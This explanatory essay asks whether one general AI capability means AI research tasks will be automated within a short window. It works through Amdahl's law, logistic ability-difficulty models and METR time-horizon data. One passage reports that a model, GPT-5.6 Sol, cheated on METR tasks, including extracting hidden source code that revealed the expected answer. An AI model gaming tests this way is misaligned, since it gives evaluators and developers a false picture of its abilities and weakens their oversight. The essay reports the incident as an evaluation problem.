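# Does one general AI capability mean that research tasks will be automated together?

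## The claim that research tasks will be automated together

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work of building better AI systems. The leading AI companies already use their own best models to write code, run experiments and grade other models' output, while people still make many of the larger choices, such as which line of research to pursue. Researchers disagree about how soon AI will take over the rest. Some think one general capability underlies nearly everything a model does, so once AI can do a good part of research, it will soon be able to do almost all of it. Others think research draws on partly separate abilities, and that AI could lag in a few of them for years.

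The idea of one general capability comes from test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way so that people can compare AI models. One benchmark might consist of graduate-level science questions, and another of real bug reports, where the model has to change the code until the project's own tests pass. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. A natural explanation is that some shared capability affects all the scores.

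Statisticians call a supposed common cause of this sort a latent variable, or factor. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from the pattern of scores it would explain. Human intelligence is a familiar example. People who score above average on a vocabulary test tend to score above average on arithmetic and shape puzzles too. Many psychologists summarise this with a general factor, a single variable on which all or nearly all the tests in a set depend positively. They calculate this factor from the test scores, and psychologists still argue about whether it corresponds to any one thing in the brain.

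### What AI research consists of

A research task is a distinct piece of AI research work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, sorts these tasks by the two main technical jobs at AI companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, and decide which ideas get scarce computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor the runs for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains, and collect datasets. The two jobs overlap in practice. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, listing more than sixty tasks.

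Toner and colleagues also rank the work roughly by how hard each kind looks to automate, from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideation or for strategy and leadership. Anyone who infers a general capability from benchmark scores is therefore inferring it mostly from the work that looks easier to automate.

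### The argument

Put as premises, the case for research tasks becoming automatable together runs like this:

1. One variable, general capability, predicts how well a model does across a very wide range of tasks.
2. The tasks that make up AI research depend on that variable, including the ones for which no good test exists.
3. General capability is rising fast.
4. The levels of capability that different research tasks require lie close together, compared with the speed of the rise.
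5. Therefore AI will become able to do nearly all research tasks within a short period.

People who make the argument often leave the fourth premise unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. For example, pupils who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at algebra too, so a single factor would account for much of the difference between pupils. Yet nearly all of them learn arithmetic years before algebra. Scores on two skills can rise together, across pupils or across AI models, even if one skill becomes good enough long before the other.

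Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes a strict version of the first two premises into an economic model of AI research. Every research task has a place on one scale of difficulty, namely the time a human expert needs to complete it. Every AI model has a threshold on the same scale, its "time horizon". The model can perform all the tasks below its threshold and none of the tasks above it. If F(h) is the fraction of all research hours that goes into tasks no longer than h, then a model with threshold h can do exactly the share F(h) of the work. Nothing else about a task matters: a week spent choosing a research direction and a week spent fixing a data pipeline come within reach on the same day. Tadepalli adopts this as an assumption, in order to turn measured trends into an automated share. (A gentler version, the logistic model, lets the chance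 of success fall off gradually as tasks get harder.)

Few people would defend so strict a claim literally. A looser form of the argument is common, and it usually depends on judgement, the part of research that looks least like a benchmark question. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay in Jack Clark's newsletter, treats the engineering side of AI development as ready for automation now, and holds that if scaling trends continue, models may become creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new directions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that "research taste", the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, may be one more capability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. It gives explaining why a joke is funny and solving linguistic riddles as precedents. These examples show that AI systems can acquire a skill they once lacked,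 but they are weaker evidence of how long the next delay will be.

### The automation window

The dispute is over the length of the automation window, the time between when AI can do a stated small share of research tasks to a required standard and when it can do nearly all of them. Authors choose different start and end points. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%, but it counts tasks across the whole world economy, not only in research. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) measures influence on progress instead of counting tasks. It compares how much faster AI would improve with 1% more human workers and with 1% more AI workers. The transition begins when the effect of the extra AI workers exceeds a tenth of the effect of the extra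 humans, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. Two forecasts of the window may therefore differ by years even if the forecasters agree about the technology.

The word "automated" needs to be defined as carefully as the endpoints. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) treats automation as a matter of degree, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. A date for automation is meaningful only with a stated success rate and standard of quality. An AI system that catches half of the failures in a large training run is a useful assistant, but the company still needs someone on call overnight. If the system catches 99.9% of them, the company may not. Quality matters too, because a program can pass its tests and still be something no colleague would want to build on. Stricter requirements delay both ends of the window,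 and they may delay the far end more if the hardest tasks are also the ones where mistakes are expensive and difficult to notice.

The claim also depends on which tasks are counted. The work changes as AI takes over parts of it, so a list made today may omit tasks that turn out to be essential in three years. AI could eventually automate every task on a fixed list, but if the list keeps growing, AI could keep automating old tasks while people work on new ones.

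### Why the last tasks matter so much

The width of the window matters because research is a process with many parts, and a process speeds up only as far as its slow parts allow. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, whose argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) concerned the gain from splitting a computation among many processors. Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl’s Law in the Multicore Era*, give the modern wording, in which an engineer makes a fraction f of a computation faster by a factor S. The same formula works for research, with s as the speedup on the automated part:

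speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

To derive the speedup, let the original project take one unit of time. The part that AI takes over used to take f and now takes f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The speedup is the old time divided by the new, or 1/(1 − f + f/s). If AI did its part instantly, f/s would be zero and the speedup would be 1/(1 − f), which is the most that speeding up that part can achieve.

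| Share of the original time automated | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Speedup if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling with unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Consider a project of 100 days. If AI does 90 days' worth of it in no time at all, ten days of human work remain, and the project goes at most 10 times faster. If AI then takes over nine of those ten days, one day remains and the limit becomes 100 times. The first 90 days of automation bought a factor of ten, and so did the next nine. This is why the last tasks decide when research accelerates sharply. (The shares are shares of time. A laboratory could automate 59 tasks out of 60 and gain very little, if the sixtieth took up half the year.)

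The formula omits at least one feature of real research that affects the numbers, which is that a laboratory can sometimes make up for less of one task with more of another. For example, it can run many cheap experiments to compensate for mediocre guesses about which would work. Tadepalli's model includes this. Its ceiling is (1 − f) raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), where σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how readily tasks substitute for one another. At σ = 0, the ceiling is the same as Amdahl's. At σ = 0.5, automating 90% of the work gives a ceiling of 100 times instead of 10. The figures in the table are therefore not predictions, and the true ceilings could be a good deal higher, though a ceiling still exists as long as people do some of the tasks.

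Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives an example from economics. Statistical calculations on large datasets are central to the field, and a computer can do in a minute what would take a person a lifetime by hand. Progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much, presumably because the other parts of the job still take as long as they did before.

Combined with the table, the two expectations about timing imply different limits on the pace of research. If the last tenth of the work becomes automatable within months of the rest, the limit rises from about ten times today's pace to a hundred times or more almost at once, and computing power or the length of training runs becomes the main constraint. If the last tenth takes another eight years, the limit stays near ten times for most of that period. Even a tenfold pace would be extraordinary, so a long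 gap doesn't guarantee a decade without major change. Anthropic makes the related point that even if its models never acquire good research taste, people who spend their time setting directions while AI does the rest can steer far more work than before.

However, it would leave more time to react. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worry that governments and companies could not oversee AI systems or adapt to them fast enough after a sudden acceleration, and they argue that preparations would have to be made beforehand. They also note that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate. Toner and colleagues point out that evidence of progress on the upper rungs of their ladder might not appear until shortly before full automation.

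### The case for separate abilities

The opposing expectation, that research tasks will not all be automated together, is based on how AI systems learn. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that models become good at what they practise, and that their uneven abilities mostly reflect their training data. On that account, "general capability" is partly an average over skills that developers happened to train at the same time, so a skill that gets little practice can stay weak while the average rises.

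Some research tasks are hard to practise. A model can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in a day, with tests to show whether each attempt succeeded. A decision about what a team should work on for the next six months produces a single ambiguous result at the end of that time, and nobody learns what the rejected options would have produced. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists ambiguous goals and slow feedback among the real conditions of AI research that benchmark results leave out. Toner and colleagues describe a suspicion that the tasks AI can do now may differ systematically from the others because they are unusually easy to specify and check. If so, rapid progress through the easy tasks would only bring researchers to the hard ones sooner. Anthropic is optimistic about research taste, but allows that the judgement of a great researcher might require a new idea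 rather than more data and computing power.

On this view, the highest-level research tasks could be automated years after the lowest-level ones. Until then, by Amdahl's law, the tasks not yet automated would limit the overall pace of research. Toner and colleagues add a variant they call the expanding pie, in which each round of automation reveals a new kind of contribution that only people can make.

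Defenders of a narrow window can reasonably reply that, in practice, AI software research has features that make it easier to automate. Forethought expects automation to be more gradual where tasks are varied, physical, slow or poorly documented. AI software research does fairly well on those counts because the work is entirely virtual, there is plenty of data online, and the experts already work for the companies that want to automate them. But these advantages are relative to designing and manufacturing chips. They give a reason to expect software research to be automated faster than chip production, but they don't show how long after writing code choosing a research direction will be automated.

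Watching how AI develops may not settle the question soon either. Toner and colleagues found that each camp could explain the other's best examples in its own terms. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, sceptics saw a limit on general intelligence, while people expecting rapid progress saw poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Both explanations are consistent with a model that fails today. They differ only on how long the failure should last after other abilities have improved.

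Evidence on that question comes from timed software and research tasks, comparisons with other kinds of work, correlations between benchmarks, and factor analyses of model scores. Training experiments are relevant to why scores rise together. Direct studies of AI systems doing research, and forecasters' models, are more relevant to how close together in time research tasks would be automated.

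## What a one-factor model predicts about timing

Even if one variable governs every research task, the length of the automation window depends on how much the tasks differ in the capability they require and on how fast capability rises. A simple formula converts these two quantities into months. It assigns each AI system one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, on the same scale, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them.

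### The logistic model

The formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate ability and difficulty from right and wrong answers. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, gives the example of 200 students sitting an exam of 50 questions. A student's percentage of correct answers is only a rough guide to ability, because it depends on which questions happened to be on the paper. Item response theory estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the whole table of answers, using this curve:

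P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The slope, a, sets how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. With a large slope, a small gain in ability takes a system from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding. With a slope near zero, success hardly depends on ability, and statisticians would say the task has a low loading on the factor.

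The formula is easier to handle in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% gives odds of 4. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the curve into a straight line:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a × (ability − difficulty)

Each extra unit of ability adds the same amount, a, to these log-odds, whether the system almost always fails at the task or almost always succeeds. The success rate therefore rises quickly around 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%.

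Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same formula to whole benchmarks, using the benchmark score in place of the chance of success. They state that no single number captures what an AI model can do, but use one for simplicity. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applies the formula to individual software and research tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measure a task's difficulty by how long skilled people needed to complete it, instead of inferring it from the AI models' results. An AI model's ability is then also a length of time, called the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the formula gives the model an even chance of success.

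Each question has its own slope in the exam, each benchmark has its own in Ho and colleagues' work, and each AI model has its own in Kwa and colleagues' work. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared several versions by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting, and the version with a single slope shared by all the AI models predicted best. The examples below therefore use one slope, except where they vary it on purpose.

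*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* also gives a theoretical reason to expect this shape. In its account, a long task is a collection of subtasks of random difficulty, and the hardest one decides the outcome. The task gets n random numbers, the AI model gets m, and the model succeeds if it has the largest number. Every number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is m/(m + n). This is exactly the logistic curve, with ln m as ability and ln n as difficulty. If n is proportional to the task's length, doubling the length halves the odds of success, which means a slope of ln 2, or about 0.69, per doubling. Real AI models can also fail on one of the easier subtasks, so this account is at best an approximation.

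### From a required success rate to a date

Suppose a laboratory will hand a task to AI once the AI succeeds at some required rate p. Putting p into the log-odds and solving for ability gives the threshold:

ability needed = difficulty + ln(p / (1 − p)) / a

At a required rate of 50%, the second term is zero, and the task passes when ability reaches the task's difficulty. A stricter requirement raises the ability needed, and raises it more when the slope is shallow.

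If ability grows by g units a month, AI reaches each threshold after the remaining distance divided by g. Subtracting the first date from the last removes today's ability from the sum:

window = (highest threshold − lowest threshold) / g

(If the window ends at 99% of tasks, the highest threshold is the one that 99% of tasks fall below.) The number of months doesn't depend on the units of ability, which are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that their formula fits the data equally well if one adds a constant to every ability and difficulty, or stretches the scale and adjusts the slopes to match. Adding a constant moves all the thresholds by the same amount, and stretching the scale multiplies the spread and the growth rate by the same factor, so neither changes the number of months.

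When all tasks share a slope and a required success rate, the second term of the threshold is the same for every task and cancels. The window is then the spread of difficulties divided by the growth rate. The one-factor assumption doesn't limit that spread. A single variable could govern every research task perfectly whether the hardest task was two doublings above the easiest or twenty.

### Why correlation does not reveal offsets

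An offset is a constant gap in difficulty between two kinds of task. Correlations between scores contain no information about it. In an invented example, a developer releases one AI model a year, each one unit higher in ability than the last. Two tests both have a slope of 1, but the second is four units harder.

| Model | Year | Test 1, log-odds | Test 1, score | Test 2, log-odds | Test 2, score |
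|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 27% | −5 | 0.7% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 50% | −4 | 2% |
| C | 3 | 1 | 73% | −3 | 5% |
| D | 4 | 2 | 88% | −2 | 12% |
| E | 5 | 3 | 95% | −1 | 27% |

Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly on the log-odds scale. But if the required success rate is 80% (a log-odds of 1.39), model D passes the first test in year 4, and no model passes the second until year 8.

The reason is in how correlation works. It compares each score with the average for the same test. Taking four units off every score on a test takes four units off the average too, so each model stands exactly as far from the average as before. An offset of forty units would leave the correlation at 1 as well, and the second test would then take another forty years. (On the raw percentages the correlation here is 0.82, because the curve bends near its ends, though the models still rank in the same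 order on both tests.)

The offset shows up in the average log-odds, which is 1 on the first test and −3 on the second. So the data can be used to predict when tasks will pass, if we look at how high the scores are as well as whether they move together. That requires a test, and there may not be one for choosing research directions. A low correlation would be no better a guide to dates than a high one, since two unrelated skills can reach the required standard in the same month.

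### A worked example in months

Ability here is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon, so one unit is one doubling. Difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for the task. *BRIDGE* (2026) justifies this choice by noting that time horizons have grown exponentially, so if ability has risen steadily, difficulty should follow the logarithm of human time. A slope of 0.6 per doubling is roughly the average for software and research tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* A doubling time of seven months is the long-run pace that Kwa and colleagues found, and four months is close to the pace since 2023 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

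For a single task, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% means raising the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, a gain of 4.4. At 0.6 per doubling, that takes 7.3 doublings.

A task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours, is 7.4 doublings longer than one that takes an hour. If the required success rate is 80%, AI reaches it on the hour-long task when its time horizon is about five hours, and on the month-long task when its time horizon is about five working months.

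Finally, suppose AI is also worse at the kind of work the month-long task involves, so that the task is as hard for AI as one fifty times longer. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, and an offset of that size is realistic for some work. In early 2025, METR estimated that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, though they were growing at a similar rate.

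| Change | Doublings | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task goes from 10% to 90% success | 7.3 | 29 | 51 |
| From hour-long to month-long tasks | 7.4 | 30 | 52 |
| Extra delay from a 50-fold offset | 5.6 | 23 | 40 |
| From hour-long tasks to month-long tasks with the offset | 13.0 | 52 | 91 |

Even with one factor, rapid growth and no dip in the trend, the gap between automating hour-long and month-long tasks is two and a half years at the faster pace, and more than four years with the offset.

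The sum treats every doubling of length as an equal step in difficulty, which may be wrong. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to METR's results instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and is close to linear in the logarithm of time elsewhere. Tasks in that flat stretch would become automatable almost together, even though their lengths span nearly four doublings. The example starts at one hour, above the flat stretch, but METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the last two and a half doublings before a working month are an extrapolation. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the line. The window would be narrower if difficulty rises more slowly than the line over those doublings, and wider if it rises faster.

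Tadepalli instead weights the tasks by the research hours they take up. Tadepalli assumes that, above some length, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), and estimates k at 1.31. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. Going from 90% of the work automated to 99% takes two and a half doublings, or ten months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes another ten. Across Tadepalli's range for k, from 0.52 to 1.87, each of these steps takes between 7 and 26 months. The estimate of k comes from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR built and timed, which may not be distributed like the work of a research laboratory.

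### Different tasks need different reliability

Requiring a higher success rate on every task delays them all equally, but mistakes do more harm in some research tasks than in others. The next table shows how much further the time horizon must grow, after AI reaches 50% success on a task, to meet the task's required success rate.

| Required success rate | Doublings after 50% | Months, doubling every 4 | Months, doubling every 7 | Doublings with a constant failure rate |
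|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3 | 9 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 15 | 26 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 7.7 | 31 | 54 | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 11.5 | 46 | 81 | 9.4 |

Two tasks of identical difficulty would thus pass about three years apart at the four-month pace if one needed 80% and the other 99.9%.

The last column uses a different curve, from Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* It assumes that an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its chance of success falls exponentially with task length. This curve predicts high reliability somewhat sooner than the logistic curve does. Its time horizon at 80% success is about three times shorter than at 50%, compared with about five times shorter for the logistic curve. Kwa and colleagues measured a gap of four to six times, which favours the logistic curve at 80%, but they had too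 few tasks to measure very high success rates with confidence.

The bottom rows of the table are correspondingly uncertain. METR notes that AI models sometimes fail tasks so short that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. To allow for these failures, one alternative METR tried multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, which caps it at 99.5%. Under that cap, an AI never reaches the reliability required for a task that needs 99.9%, however capable it becomes, unless someone builds a system of checks around it.

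### Tasks of the same length

The slope of 0.6 comes from pooling many tasks and is misleading as a description of any one of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, an OpenAI model, a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's figures for tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the pooled curve gave the right chance of success for each task.

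Tasks of equal length differ a good deal in difficulty, so the curve for a single task is probably steeper than the pooled one. Part of the unanimity may also come from quirks of one AI model on one task, which would be a departure from the one-factor model. If every task had a perfectly sharp threshold, as in Tadepalli's model, and thresholds varied among tasks of the same length, the pooled curve would show the share of those tasks that AI can do. That share would still take 7.3 doublings, or 29 months, to rise from a tenth to nine tenths. Someone whose job is one such task would see AI become good at it abruptly, while a laboratory with hundreds of them would see the change spread over more than two years.

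The scatter therefore widens the window. If research tasks were spread evenly on a log scale from an hour to a month, and their difficulty varied this much around what their length predicts, AI would go from being able to do a tenth of them to nine tenths in about 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months, compared with 24 if difficulty depended only on length.

Assuming steady exponential growth, Moss's average forecast for when AI will reach 80% success on a month-long task is February 2029 for a task of typical difficulty and October 2030 for one drawn at random. This 20-month gap is probably too large. Moss's estimate of how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length includes errors in the human completion times, many of which are rough guesses. A statistician who works with METR also got much longer 80% horizons from a similar analysis.

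A shallow slope can also make the doubling time a poor measure of speed. How fast success rates rise depends on the slope multiplied by the growth rate, which gives the yearly increase in log-odds. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling and three doublings a year, log-odds rise by 1.8 a year. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, had experienced workers judge AI output on thousands of text-based job tasks. They found a doubling time of only 2.7 months, shorter than METR's. But their slope was about 0.08 per doubling, so log-odds rose by only about 0.36 a year, and going from 10% to 90% success would take twelve years. A nearly flat curve that shifts up very slightly produces a very short doubling time and almost no new automation, a problem that Mertens and colleagues warn about themselves.

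### Growth that speeds up

The formula assumes that ability grows at a constant rate. If AI speeds up research as it takes over parts of it, later thresholds arrive sooner than the formula suggests, and the window is the sum of the times taken by each doubling. Suppose the doubling time starts at four months and drops to two months halfway through the doublings between hour-long and month-long tasks. The first 3.7 doublings take 15 months and the rest take 7, so the window shrinks from 30 months to about 22.

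Gradual acceleration has a similar effect. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same range also takes about 22 months. The 50-fold offset, which added 23 months under steady growth, now adds only about 8, because those extra doublings come last, when growth is fastest. Acceleration therefore shortens the delay most for the most difficult tasks.

Moss's forecasts show the same compression with trends fitted to METR's data. Four of the growth shapes Moss tried fit the past about equally well. With steady exponential growth, the average date for a one-month time horizon is September 2028 and for a 125-year horizon July 2032, a gap of 46 months. With a quadratic trend, where ability itself accelerates, the gap is 25 months. Another of the four, in which ability levels off, almost never reaches even the one-month horizon. The choice of shape affects the gap at least as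 much as any plausible error in the measured slope, and the data up to early 2026 were not enough to tell which shape is right.

Tadepalli uses an estimate from earlier work that algorithmic progress accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and growth in computing power accounts for the rest. Suppose automation doubled the pace of algorithmic progress but did not affect the supply of chips. The doubling time would fall from four months to about 2.7. The 30-month window would shrink to about 20 months if this happened at the start, or about 25 if it happened at the midpoint. Halving the doubling time would require algorithmic progress a little over three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a speedup that large may not be possible until some of the later tasks are automated. Growth could also slow. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight at the midpoint, the window would lengthen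 to 44 months.

### Two factors, or a few exceptions

Suppose instead that most research tasks depend on one factor, which doubles every four months, and a few depend on a second, which doubles every eight. If AI is seven doublings away from passing both kinds of task, it will pass the first kind in 28 months and the second in 56. Unequal growth delays more distant tasks by more, whereas an offset delays every task in the slower group by the same amount. Measured doubling times differ by this much or more between kinds of work. METR found about 3 months for problems from a mathematics contest and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software.

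Scores might not reveal this in advance. If each factor rises by a constant amount from one AI model to the next, scores that depend on the first factor correlate perfectly, on the log-odds scale, with scores that depend on the second, even if one factor rises faster than the other. To tell whether there is one factor or two, researchers need AI models that are strong on one factor and weak on the other, or a record of levels over time.

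A small group of exceptions is even easier to miss. If 57 of sixty research tasks correlate perfectly with one another and the other three are unrelated to them and to each other, a single factor accounts for 95% of the variation in scores. That would look like excellent evidence for a general capability, but AI could become able to do the other three tasks at any time. When that happens determines the end of the window if it is set at 99% of the tasks, but has no effect if it is set at 95%.

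A task can be delayed for a long time even if it is partly related to the factor. With a slope of 0.05 per doubling, raising success on a task from 10% to 90% takes 88 doublings, or 29 years at the four-month pace. METR treats slopes below 0.25 as a sign that human time predicts success too weakly for a time horizon to mean much. It found such slopes in video understanding, where questions about longer videos were hardly more difficult. AI models answered more than half of the questions about hour-long videos correctly, so the shallow slope did not indicate weak ability. Before concluding from a shallow slope that a research task will be automated late, one would need to know whether success on it also fails to improve as AI models get better at everything else.

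### What a narrow window requires

With a four-month doubling time, the window lasts no more than a year only if all the thresholds fit within three doublings, an eightfold range of task length such as one to eight working days. With a seven-month doubling time, the range is only about threefold. Offsets and the scatter among tasks of equal length also have to fit within this range, so the difficulties must be closely spaced.

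The slopes must also be steep, or differences in required reliability will take up the whole range. If some tasks need 80% success and others of equal difficulty need 99%, three doublings cover the difference only if the slope is at least about 1.1, nearly twice METR's average. Faster growth relaxes both requirements. If the doubling time is two months, a year contains six doublings, so the range of lengths widens to 64-fold and a slope of 0.6 is just enough.

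Fast growth in the factor helps little with a task that barely loads on it. So nearly all the tasks that count towards the end of the window need high loadings.

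## Evidence from timed software and research tasks

Most of the slopes and doubling times in those calculations come from METR's timed tasks. The results also test the one-factor idea directly, because many AI models have attempted the same tasks, and METR rated each task's difficulty by how long it takes humans rather than by how the models did. If one number per model and one per task predict nearly all the passes and failures, the argument's first premise holds, at least for this kind of work. The wrong predictions matter too, because a task that is much harder for AI than its length suggests will become automatable late.

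### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025, using 170 tasks and 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025. It has five steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and offered bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that a single very slow attempt doesn't distort much. If METR had no successful timed attempt, its researchers estimated the length.
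2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, with the same tools that the people had. A program scores the attempts, and METR converts partial scores to a pass or a fail by comparing them with what people achieved.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's passes and failures, using the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. Tasks from a large group of similar ones get less weight each, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen independent pieces of evidence.
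4. METR reads the 50% and 80% time horizons off the curve.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The gradient gives the doubling time.

The first estimated doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are used only in the last step, so the curve-fitting does not itself make the horizons grow steadily.

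The shortest tasks take a few seconds, such as identifying the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom graphics-processor code that makes a financial simulation 30 times faster. The suite also includes RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended machine learning research problems, which METR counts as eight hours each.

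### From one hour to a working week

| AI model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 hours | 7 hours on private tasks alone |
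| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | Only five tasks are that long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No robust figure | 11 to more than 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | New set of tasks |

(Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI the GPT models.)

The January figures come from Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. With the new set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the estimates for old models went down and those for recent ones went up. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. At these three rates, the 7.4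 doublings between hour-long and month-long tasks would take 40, 32 and 22 months, so changing the tasks and starting year nearly halves the predicted time.

Several research tasks became doable almost together with Claude Opus 4.6. Its 12-hour time horizon fell to about seven hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks, and RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the difference. Opus 4.5 solved one of the five RE-Bench tasks every time and had success rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% on the other four. Opus 4.6, for which METR published a figure two months later, reached 86% on one of those four and 100% on the other three. The time horizon had grown by 1.2 doublings, which at a slope of 0.6 should have raised a 25% success rate to only about 40%.

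Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR's explanation is that the RE-Bench tasks all involve optimising something, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. The tasks also have the same nominal length. A jump in a fairly narrow skill would have produced the same result, so the case supports the view that similar research tasks will be automated within a short time of each other, but it has little bearing on how much time will separate automating code optimisation from automating the choice of a research direction.

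By the spring of 2026 the suite was almost too easy to measure the best models. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The lowest and highest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. The lowest is the most relevant to automation, since a laboratory gains nothing from a result that exploits a bug in the test. But METR considered none of the three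 robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. They added open-ended tasks and others that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is 2.1 doublings longer than a working week, so at that pace a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues originally extrapolated that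 it would arrive between late 2028 and early 2031.

### How much of AI success human time explains

In the original data, human time predicts AI results well. Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all their AI models on each task and compared the averages with the logarithm of human time. Human time accounted for 83% of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.83), which corresponds to a correlation of 0.91. The average correlation between one AI model's results and another's was 0.73. However, averaging over many models reduces the effect of differences between them, so human time would probably predict any one model's results less well.

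Kwa and colleagues also looked at the residuals, the differences between each model's actual success rate on a task and the rate its curve predicts. The residuals of different models had an average correlation of 0.40, so when one model did better than predicted on a task, the others tended to as well. Some tasks are therefore harder for AI models in general than their length suggests. A one-factor model can account for this by giving each task its own difficulty, separate from its length. But the correlation could also come from a second ability that some tasks need and some models share.

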